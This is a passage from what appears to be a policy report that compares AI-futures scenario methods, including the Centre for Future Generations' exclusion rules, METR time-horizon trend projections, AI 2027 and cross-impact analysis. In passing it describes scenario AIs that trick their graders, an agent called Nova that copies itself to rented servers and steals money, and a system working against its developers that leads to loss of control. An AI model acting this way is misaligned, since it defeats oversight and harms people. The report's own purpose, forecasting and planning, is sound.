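The revised set still excludes British policy, and the Office declines to estimate how likely each scenario is. Augmented Growth seems to include one British action anyway, because in it the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed on safety standards with other allies. A British official who tested a proposal for such standards against this scenario would find that the scenario already assumes the proposal succeeded.

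The Office also notes that it generally assumes in its scenarios that more capable AI will be more widely adopted. It acknowledges that law, cost or distrust could keep adoption low even if capability is high, but none of the five scenarios shows this. The evidence review describes how high and low states of each uncertainty affect the others, sometimes in either direction. Poor security, for example, could undermine cooperation or prompt it. If the Office scored these effects, it would have most of a cross-impact matrix and could test which of its scenarios are internally consistent.

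### The Centre for Future Generations' exclusion rules

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published its exclusion rules, so readers can check them. It began with what it describes as 25 parameters, although it lists only 22, and kept nine that it considered relevant to decisions and reasonably independent of each other. Each is either true or false:

- AI agents can do common office tasks reliably.
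- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
- A method exists that keeps even superhuman AI aligned with its developer's goals.
- The United States has only a narrow lead over China.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others.
- Powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are available.
- The US and Chinese governments are in an escalating AI race.
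- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding AI safety agreement.

Nine true-or-false parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and lists four rules. The rules act on separate groups of parameters, so the total left is the product of the numbers left in each group. Automated research, alignment and the US–China race have eight combinations, of which five remain. The lead over China, the front-runner and the agreement also have eight, of which seven remain. Open-weight models and guardrails have four, of which three remain. No rule affects office agents, so both of that parameter's states remain. That leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations.

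The table applies the rules one at a time. The number that each removes depends on the order, but the final totals do not.

| Combinations excluded | Main reason | Removed | Left | Left without automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None* | | | 512 | 256 |
| A front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no agreement | contradiction | 64 | 448 | 224 |
| A US–China race without automated research | implausibility | 112 | 336 | 112 |
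| Unsolved alignment without automated research | relevance | 56 | 280 | 56 |
| One pairing of open-weight models and guardrails | relevance | 70 | 210 | 42 |

Automated research is present in half of the original combinations and in four-fifths of those that remain. In all 42 remaining combinations without it, somebody has solved alignment, because the rule removes every combination that has neither automated research nor solved alignment. The Centre cannot have meant this. It argues that without automated research AI is less likely to become highly capable, so alignment matters less. That is a reason to leave alignment unspecified in slower scenarios, but the rule makes those scenarios include a way to align superhuman systems that nobody has built.

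Whether the front-runner rule makes sense depends on which of the Centre's definitions a reader uses. In the list of parameters, a narrow lead means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. An American company cannot also be a year ahead of everyone, so the rule removes a real contradiction. But the explanation of the rule defines the same parameter as a US lead of at least a year. Under that definition, an American front-runner would satisfy both conditions, and the rule would remove a coherent future. A Chinese front-runner is a problem under either definition, because no parameter distinguishes a Chinese lead from an American one.

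The open-weight rule has a similar fault. The Centre explains that it kept cases of misuse and dropped powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less useful to policy makers. But the pairing it lists for removal is powerful open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, where misuse is most likely. It may have listed the pairing it meant to keep. Either way 210 combinations remain, but not the same ones. The definition of guardrails adds to the confusion because it covers closed models and biological design tools, whose guardrails could work perfectly while criminals misuse an open-weight model.

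The Centre excludes a US–China race without automated research because it doubts that governments would make AI a security priority before AI could accelerate its own development. That is a political judgement, and the two governments might well race towards a capability that neither has yet. The Centre's own notes on its Arms Race scenario describe a state-backed training run that produces a leap in automated research. A parameter that records only whether automated research happens does not capture whether it came before or after the race began.

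The listed rules also allow some odd combinations. In 84 of the 210, AI agents can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do routine office work. In 48, the United States and China are racing for a decisive advantage while both belong to a binding agreement to restrict AI. Either might be possible for a time, and the Centre may have removed some of these combinations later by judgement, but a reader cannot tell from the rules whether it did.

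The Centre's team made most of the remaining choices by judgement. It grouped the surviving combinations into about ten archetypes, deciding in internal discussions which futures it had to include and which variations were too minor to keep. It then wrote five scenarios with two endings each. Twenty outside experts, none with a direct industry affiliation, commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in war, but in response to the comments it added an ending in which hostile blocs avoid direct conflict.

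The stories, which *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells year by year, do not repeat the alignment rule's mistake. In The Plateau, AI systems learn to trick the programs that grade them. In Big AI, agents speed up research by about half, well short of threefold, and still make serious errors. Neither story mentions a solution to alignment, so both resemble combinations that the rules had removed. Readers therefore have to check the stories as well as the rules to find the scenarios' underlying assumptions.

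Serious misalignment also appears in Diplomacy, a slower scenario than the fastest one. An AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before its developer and the US government shut it down. The alarm this causes leads to international cooperation. But AI is already helping to improve itself in Diplomacy, so the scenario does not show a loss of control under slow progress. The two slower scenarios do not show one either, and their main dangers are misuse and the power of a few companies.

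This agrees with the Canadian workshop scenarios, which also paired weaker AI with better control, and partly with the British set. But the agreement is weaker evidence because the three sets had contributors in common and could easily share an assumption. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote up the Canadian scenarios, were among the experts the Centre consulted, as were Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, who also advised on the British revision. The unit should therefore write at least one scenario in which progress is slow and people lose control anyway.

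## Projecting a trend and adjusting it for possible events

Trend-impact analysis treats the speed of AI progress as a quantity that changes from month to month, whereas the scenario sets so far treat it as one of a few states, such as slow or explosive. If there is a suitable trend to extend, the government unit can use this method to ask when AI might take over AI research and how an event before then would change the date.

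### From a baseline to a range

An analyst first makes a baseline by fitting a curve to past data and extending it as if nothing unprecedented will happen. The analyst then lists events that could bend the curve and asks experts for four estimates about each: how likely it is by a given date, how long the curve would take to respond, how large the effect would be at its peak, and how much of it would last. A computer simulates the period thousands of times, each time randomly drawing which events happen and when, and adding their effects to the baseline. The analyst then takes a median and a range from the results.

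The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year. After *t* months, the baseline is

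horizon = 27 × 2^(*t*/3.6) hours

which gives about 2,740 hours after 24 months, or 16 months of full-time work.

There is a specific reason to expect a bend. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an earlier version of the data, compares the tenfold annual growth with a rate of about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. Suppose one comes in month 6 and lengthens the doubling time to 7.2 months, close to the old pace. The horizon after 24 months is then

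27 × 2^(6/3.6) × 2^(18/7.2) ≈ 485 hours

or about three months of work.

Now suppose the slowdown has a 40 per cent chance of starting at some point in the 24 months, with every month equally likely. These are the results:

| Slowdown starts | Chance | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Months 0–6 | 10% | 270–485 hours |
| Months 6–12 | 10% | 485–865 hours |
| Months 12–18 | 10% | 865–1,540 hours |
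| Months 18–24 | 10% | 1,540–2,740 hours |
| Not at all | 60% | 2,740 hours |

The median is still 2,740 hours, because most runs have no slowdown, but one run in ten ends below 485.

Some events have their largest effect early, and then part of it wears off. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a blockade of Taiwan cuts off the supply of advanced chips within the first ten months. The blockade has no effect on the horizon for two months. Over the next six, the horizon falls two doublings behind the baseline, and then other suppliers help it recover to one doubling behind. If the blockade starts in month 6, the horizon in month 14 is 100 hours instead of 400, and after 24 months it is 1,370 hours instead of 2,740. With both the slowdown and the blockade in the simulation, the median falls to about 2,370 hours and the lowest tenth of runs end below 420. These figures assume that a blockade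 doesn't change the probability of the slowdown, an assumption that cross-impact analysis drops.

### Choosing the trend and its shape

The simulated range leaves out uncertainty about the baseline. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. With a doubling time of 210 days, the horizon would reach only about 300 hours after 24 months. Only 4 per cent of the runs in the two-event simulation end that low. The choice of years to fit can therefore matter more than any event on the list.

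A longer data series does not settle the choice, because the trend may have changed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own codebase after pretraining and before any further training. The prediction error fell slowly from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times faster. Anyone extending the trend in December 2025 would have used the slow rate, supported by four years of data.

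Measurement error affects projected dates less than it first appears to. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. An error of that size in the horizons shifts the whole curve by about four months. But if the doubling time changes by 10 per cent in either direction, the projected horizon after 24 months ranges from 1,800 to 4,600 hours.

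Single data points can also mislead. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra extended the trend and forecast a median horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, this felt much too conservative to her because a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, since METR had few tasks long enough to test it. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, though the comparison is rough because the figure comes from a newer, harder set of tasks.

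The shape of the curve is harder to check than its slope. METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) dropped this assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some models may have progressed quickly through this easier range, making the historical trend look faster than the underlying improvement.

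Growth could also be faster than exponential. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches about 37,000 hours after 24 months, more than 13 times the baseline. It becomes infinite after 36 months, because the doubling times 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … add up to 3.6/0.1 = 36. An infinite horizon would mean that AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, which is not absurd. But the date depends almost entirely on the assumed 10 per cent. With 5 per cent, the horizon would become infinite after 72 months.

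The list of events is also incomplete. Both events in the example slow AI down, so no run can end above the baseline. Suppose the unit had included a third event, in which AI takes over much of AI research and halves the doubling time to 1.8 months. If this happened in month 6, the horizon would reach about 88,000 hours, or 44 years of work. A 10 per cent chance of this would hardly move the median but would add more than 8,000 hours to the average, which is one reason to report percentiles.

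This event also depends on the trend it changes, because AI will take over research when it becomes capable enough. If that requires a horizon of 500 hours, it happens in month 15 on the baseline, but not until just after month 24 if growth slows in month 6. The unit should therefore tie the event to a level of the horizon instead of a date, so that an early slowdown also postpones the acceleration.

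### From hours to a decision

The unit wants to know whether AI will do most AI research, so it has to decide what horizon in hours that requires. Suppose it chooses 1,000 hours. In the two-event simulation, 75 per cent of runs reach that horizon within 24 months.

If Race and Calm are the only possible scenarios and *q* is the chance of Race, monitoring has an average payoff of 8 − 7*q*, while emergency capacity scores 6 in both. Monitoring is better only if *q* is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If the 75 per cent chance of automated research is also the chance of Race, monitoring averages only 2.75 and emergency capacity is much better. But if automating research requires a horizon of 3,000 hours, no simulated run reaches that in time and monitoring is better. The decision therefore depends on the horizon required to automate research, which the simulation does not establish, although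 it projects the horizon itself precisely.

Experts have no settled estimate of the horizon AI would need to become an "automated coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Between January and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon this required, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. By August, he and his colleagues doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to the milestone.

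### AI 2027 as a story built on trends

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had already tried to work out the trend's consequences in its first scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence. For 2025 and 2026, the group relied heavily on straight lines for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They bend the lines upwards in 2027, when AI begins to speed up AI research substantially. *AI 2027* therefore applies the logic of trend-impact analysis to a single run in which every event is certain to happen.

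The dates come from two models. The timelines model estimates when AI could replace the company's programmers. One of its methods extends the trend in METR's horizon to the length this would require. The takeoff model covers the period from then to superintelligence. For each step, it estimates how long human researchers would need and divides that time by how much AI speeds up their work. For example, a step that would take people four years takes just under ten months if AI makes research five times as fast. Each step increases the speedup, so later steps take less time than they otherwise would.

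In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026 and a factor of three by January 2027. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress and computing power for the rest, so a factor of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by about 25 per cent. The takeoff takes all of 2027, although Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower.

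The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They had no particular ending in mind, and writing in order forced them to make each period follow from the one before. But each period also depends on all the earlier ones being right, so the uncertainty accumulates. A story with ten uncertain events, each 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, has only an 11 per cent chance of coming true in full.

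In the first ending, the race, OpenBrain keeps using a system that its own researchers suspect of working against them, and people permanently lose control. The team then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, the slowdown, in which the company shuts that system down and goes back to models that people can monitor. The two endings show how much could depend on one decision at the leading company. They are less useful for the unit's choice because both start from fast progress with inadequate alignment, which is close to Race, and nothing in them resembles Tangle, Calm or Drift.

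The year 2027 was the mode, or single most likely year, in Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecasts for artificial general intelligence, though many readers took the title as the date when the group expected it. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The medians are later than the mode because AI can arrive only slightly sooner than expected but much later. For example, Lifland's August 2026 forecast for an automated coder gives a 10 per cent chance by June 2027, 50 per cent by January 2030 and 90 per cent only by October 2070.

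A planner who worries about having too little time can reasonably choose a scenario set in the modal year, but it is a poor guide to how much time to expect. The team added a note to the website in November 2025 to keep readers from using it that way.

### Criticism and revisions

The main technical dispute is about the shape of the curve. The timelines model allowed for growth faster than exponential, and as the 36-month example showed, such a curve can produce an early date almost regardless of where it starts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) acknowledged two "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method. One is that people disagree strongly about how far growth will outpace an exponential, and the answer can change the forecast enormously. The other is the unknown threshold.

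Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concede in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the curve in their originally published graph was also wrong. METR's 80 per cent horizon grew at 66 per cent of the pace predicted by that curve, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of the model at AI 2027's speed. The error did not affect the story's internal logic, but it gave readers the wrong curve for checking the forecast.

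The group responded by looking for other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. Its preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that the automated coder required an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Methods based on time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues find this agreement somewhat encouraging, but the methods share a model and rely on the judgement of the same three people.

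The inputs are also uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it.

After *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo and Lifland first moved their forecasts later, then earlier. Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and to November 2027 in August. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. The group had promised to revise in both directions and did so, but a government unit that tied its budget to these medians would have had to change its plans several times within two years.

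### How the predictions have fared

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. They revised this to about 75 per cent in July, after more data had come in, and to 70–90 per cent in August. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, below the scenario's prediction of 85 per cent. AI also sped up research less than they had predicted. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and most of the qualitative predictions were accurate. For example, the scenario correctly predicted that personal-assistant agents would appear in mid-2025 and struggle to find regular users. The scenario's own team graded the predictions, though it published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

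In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. If computing power grows as before and accounts for half of progress, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast. Their own model, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group.

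They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. One of their methods keeps only the simulated runs that match METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027. That median relies on a few runs of a model that had just failed, for reasons they have not yet established. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

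METR's estimate is itself uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important input to the group's revision.

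*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. Naam estimates that on 1 September METR's trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of roughly 12 and 9 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* predicts.

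Naam's figures are strong evidence that a 27-hour benchmark result doesn't justify leaving AI alone with three days of real work, but they are weaker evidence about how fast research is moving. A company can speed up its research with AI that completes thousands of short tasks under supervision. METR's estimate also concerns Anthropic, which supplied little of Naam's data, and some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower any model's success rate. Naam discusses the last two objections in his article. He and METR could both be right about what they measured. In that case, the unit would need to monitor the pace of research directly instead of inferring it from task length.

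### Whether the trend reaches the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In their view, even after AI systems become capable, businesses still have to find uses for them, build the infrastructure, change how people work and become confident that the systems are reliable.

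The two teams later met to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. According to the Asterisk essay, they all expect AI to behave like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything top human experts can, and they agree that it would stop being normal if it reached that point within a decade. They disagree about how it would get that capable. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such AI needs a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace of progress, and that companies therefore cannot build it in a laboratory by making models larger. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research.

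Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with *AI 2027* about what benchmark scores show. They doubt that a superhuman score on a programming test means that AI can replace programmers, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that a gap exists between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller.

METR's latest results give the sceptics some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability since 2024, but cautions that the acceleration may be weaker where answers are hard to check. Choices of research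 direction are hard to check, so models could have a long time horizon on software tasks while improving slowly at the judgement that research requires.

Employment figures are less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market by mid-2026. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June and had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Anthropic's model Claude. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it also fits *AI 2027*, in which the decisive automation happens inside a few AI companies, so a takeoff could begin there before most offices adopt AI.

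### Three economies from one model

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones, McCrory and two other economists have since worked out what different views about AI would mean for the American economy by 2030. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They vary the parameters of a single model instead of extending a trend and adding events. They give no probabilities for the scenarios, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes McCrory as saying that the scenarios "are not predetermined".

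The model multiplies the share of work that AI can affect by the share of cases in which people actually use it. In the modest scenario both are 20 per cent, so AI has a part in 4 per cent of the economy's tasks. In the extreme scenario they are 50 and 60 per cent, which makes 30 per cent. Other parameters set how much AI raises productivity on each task, how often it replaces the worker instead of helping, how many new tasks it creates for people, and how easily displaced workers find other jobs. "Cognitive workers" covers management, professional, sales and office jobs. These are the results for 2030:

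| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDP above its path without AI** | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| **Annual GDP growth** | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Labour's share of income** | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| **Unemployment, cognitive workers** | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been, while wages in other jobs are a third higher.

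All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and follow smooth curves from there, so nearly all the difference between them appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues conclude that the calm labour market of 2026 fits a modest future and the early stage of an extreme one equally well. A ministry that relies on unemployment to judge which scenario is unfolding may therefore find out too late to prepare.

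Their assumptions are unusually easy to trace. The paper gives a source for each parameter or marks it as an assumption, and anyone can change the main ones in Anthropic's online tool, *What will our economic future look like?*. The paper also tests two parameters shared by all three scenarios. If businesses can add capital less easily than assumed, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2 per cent below its path without AI instead of 9.7 per cent above it. If wages in cognitive jobs adjust instantly, unemployment among cognitive workers is only 2.6 per cent, but their wages fall by 42 per cent. The 17.9 per cent in the table therefore depends on how quickly employers cut pay as well as on AI.

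The three scenarios still leave out important combinations. AI becomes both more capable and more disruptive for workers from the modest scenario to the extreme one, although nothing in the model ties the two together. A footnote combines the substantial scenario's capability with the extreme scenario's disruption, and assumes that capital is hard to add. GDP is then 7.2 per cent higher, but labour income falls, and keeping cognitive workers' incomes where they would have been takes 84 per cent of the GDP gain. In the main extreme scenario, the gain is almost three times those workers' loss. A finance ministry that saw only the three main scenarios could conclude that the more AI disrupts work, the more money there will be to compensate people.

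Korinek and colleagues commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The answers suggest that many people do not expect capability and disruption to rise together. The median answer for AI's capabilities falls between the substantial and extreme scenarios, but the median answer for the share of AI use that replaces workers is slightly below the modest scenario. With the survey's answers as inputs, the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6 per cent, which is close to the substantial scenario even though the assumptions about how AI will be used are very different.

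For the unit, the model's structure matters more than its parameters. Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with accounts such as *AI 2027*, but their model leaves out catastrophic risks and some of the feedback between automation and research. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1 per cent by 2030, because physical tasks limit the effect. The researchers acknowledge that this is probably an underestimate. No parameter setting can produce the runaway acceleration of *AI 2027* or a loss of control, because AI in the model does what its owners want even when a user moves every slider to its maximum.

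## Estimating how events change each other's probability

The simulation of AI progress assumed that a blockade of Taiwan would leave the chance of a slowdown unchanged. Cross-impact analysis avoids this kind of assumption by asking experts to estimate how likely each event is, and how likely it would become if another event happened. From their answers, an analyst can work out a probability for every combination of events, including ones nobody has thought to write as a scenario.

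*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes a game made for Kaiser Aluminum in which each card showed a future event and its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the probabilities of the other events. In 1968 Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program, which played it many times, taking the events in random order, and counted how often each one occurred. They rated each event's impact on another from −10 to +10. Norman Dalkey later replaced these ratings with conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event given that another has happened. This made the answers easier to check, because conditional probabilities have to obey the laws of probability, whereas no similar rule determines whether an impact should be rated +6 or +4.

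### What one answer implies about another

Suppose the government unit's experts put the chance that AI does most AI research by 2030 at 40 per cent (event A). They put the chance that AI runs critical systems with little human involvement at 30 per cent (event B), rising to 60 per cent if A happens. They have now also settled how likely B is without A, because the overall chance of B is an average over futures with and without A:

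P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

0.3 = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × P(B given not A)

P(B given not A) must therefore be 0.1. An expert who thinks it should be 0.25, because power companies would automate anyway, has to change another answer as well, for example by raising the overall probability of B to 0.39.

There are also limits on P(B given A). Since P(B given not A) has to lie between 0 and 1,

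(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A) ≤ P(B given A) ≤ P(B) / P(A)

The upper limit here is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The calculated lower limit is negative, so the limit is zero. An expert who answers 90 per cent has contradicted an earlier answer, and only the expert can decide which answer to change. Gordon considers this correction one of the method's main benefits.

The check is valid only if the experts took the other events into account when they gave the initial probabilities. In some versions of the method, experts estimate each event's probability as if none of the others had happened, and the simulation adds the events' effects on each other afterwards. The unit has to tell its experts which kind of probability it wants, or one expert's 30 per cent will mean something different from another's.

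### Three events and eight scenarios

The experts also consider a third event, that alignment methods are inadequate for the most capable systems. They give it a 50 per cent chance overall, 80 per cent if AI does most AI research, and 50 per cent if AI runs critical systems. Each pair of events passes the check above, but the answers still contradict each other.

Estimates of how events change each other's probability can contradict one another, as an example with 100 imagined futures shows. In 40 of them, AI does most AI research. Of these 40, 24 have high autonomy in critical systems and 32 have inadequate alignment. These add up to 56, which is 16 more than 40, so at least 16 futures must have both. Across all 100 futures, 30 have high autonomy. If only half of those 30 had inadequate alignment, just 15 futures would have both, which is too few. The share of high-autonomy futures with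 inadequate alignment must therefore be at least 16/30, or about 53 per cent.

Suppose the experts reconsider and change it to 70 per cent. The answers are now coherent, but the chance that all three events happen could still be anywhere from 16 to 21 per cent. For the table, we assume that once we know who does the research, the autonomy of critical systems gives no further information about alignment. This assumption fits the revised answer of 70 per cent and makes the chance of all three 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 19.2 per cent. The last column shows the result of ignoring the links between events and multiplying their initial probabilities.

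| AI research | AI autonomy in critical systems | Alignment methods | Chance | Chance if the events were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| automated | high | inadequate | 19.2% | 6% |
| automated | high | adequate | 4.8% | 6% |
| automated | low | inadequate | 12.8% | 14% |
| automated | low | adequate | 3.2% | 14% |
| human-led | high | inadequate | 1.8% | 9% |
| human-led | high | adequate | 4.2% | 9% |
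| human-led | low | inadequate | 16.2% | 21% |
| human-led | low | adequate | 37.8% | 21% |

The most dangerous combination, in the top row, is more than three times as likely as it would be if the events were independent. It is also the second most likely of the eight combinations, yet none of the unit's scenarios so far includes it. The Race and Thaw scenarios have automated research and inadequate alignment, but people still run the critical systems in both.

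The table can also inform the unit's choice. In the illustrative case, monitoring fails in the three rows where alignment is inadequate and AI automates AI research, runs critical systems with high autonomy, or both. The probabilities of these rows add up to 33.8 per cent, compared with 29 per cent if the events were independent. A unit willing to accept a chance of failure of up to 30 per cent would therefore keep monitoring if it ignored the links between events and drop it if it accounted for them.

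### Simulating and correcting the answers

Gordon and Hayward's successors ran simulations to turn the experts' answers into final probabilities. The program picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, adjusts the odds of the other events, then picks another. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Inadequate alignment starts at 50 per cent, or odds of 1. If automated research happens, that rises to 80 per cent, or odds of 4, so the program multiplies the odds by 4. High autonomy alone raises it from 50 to 70 per cent, so the program multiplies the odds by 2.33.

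If both events happen and the program applies both multipliers, the odds of inadequate alignment become 9.33, or a chance of 90 per cent. But the chance in the table is 80 per cent, because high autonomy is linked to inadequate alignment only through the tendency of both to accompany automated research. The simulation therefore counts the influence of automated research twice. Experts who answer questions about pairs of events don't estimate how two events together change the probability of a third, so that estimate comes from the program's formula.

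Duperrin and Godet (1974), of France's Atomic Energy Commission, made a similar complaint in *Prospective des systèmes*. They found that each formula gave a different result for the same example, and that many methods still produced incoherent probabilities. In their alternative, SMIC, experts estimate the probability of each event, and its probability if each other event does and does not happen. The method then looks for probabilities of the complete scenarios that come as close as possible to these estimates. None can be negative and they must add up to 1, which guarantees that the final probabilities are coherent. Closeness is measured by squaring the gap between the estimated and fitted probability of each pair of outcomes, then adding up the squares. The Millennium Project's *Structural Analysis* explains that planners then choose their exploratory scenarios from the most probable ones.

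The unit could use SMIC on its experts' original answers, including the impossible 50 per cent. SMIC changes the answers only slightly, raising the chance of inadequate alignment given high autonomy from 50 to 51 per cent and lowering the chance given automated research from 80 to 79. However, it also gives two of the eight scenarios a probability of exactly zero. One combines automated research with adequate alignment and people in charge of critical systems, which is about the best outcome a fast transition could have. The other combines human-led research with inadequate alignment and high autonomy, as in Drift.

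No expert called either scenario impossible. Both get a probability of zero because the nearest coherent set of answers is at the edge of the coherent range, where some scenarios must have zero probability. A group that let the program correct its answers and read only the ranking would assume without noticing that slow progress cannot lead to Drift. It should ask the experts to resolve the contradiction themselves, and to say whether any scenario with a probability of zero is impossible.

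Even when the answers are coherent, choosing the most probable scenarios can also exclude ones with severe consequences. The four most likely rows in the table account for 86 per cent of the total probability. Drift is the least likely, at 1.8 per cent, so the group would leave it out even if it could lead to a permanent loss of control.

SMIC also ignores the order of events. Duperrin and Godet accepted this because ten events would otherwise require about ten million parameters. In an AI transition, the order could matter more than which events occur, since solving alignment a year after AI takes over AI research may be too late. The unit can include some of the order in its event definitions, for example by asking whether alignment methods are adequate when AI takes over research.

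### Ranges instead of single figures

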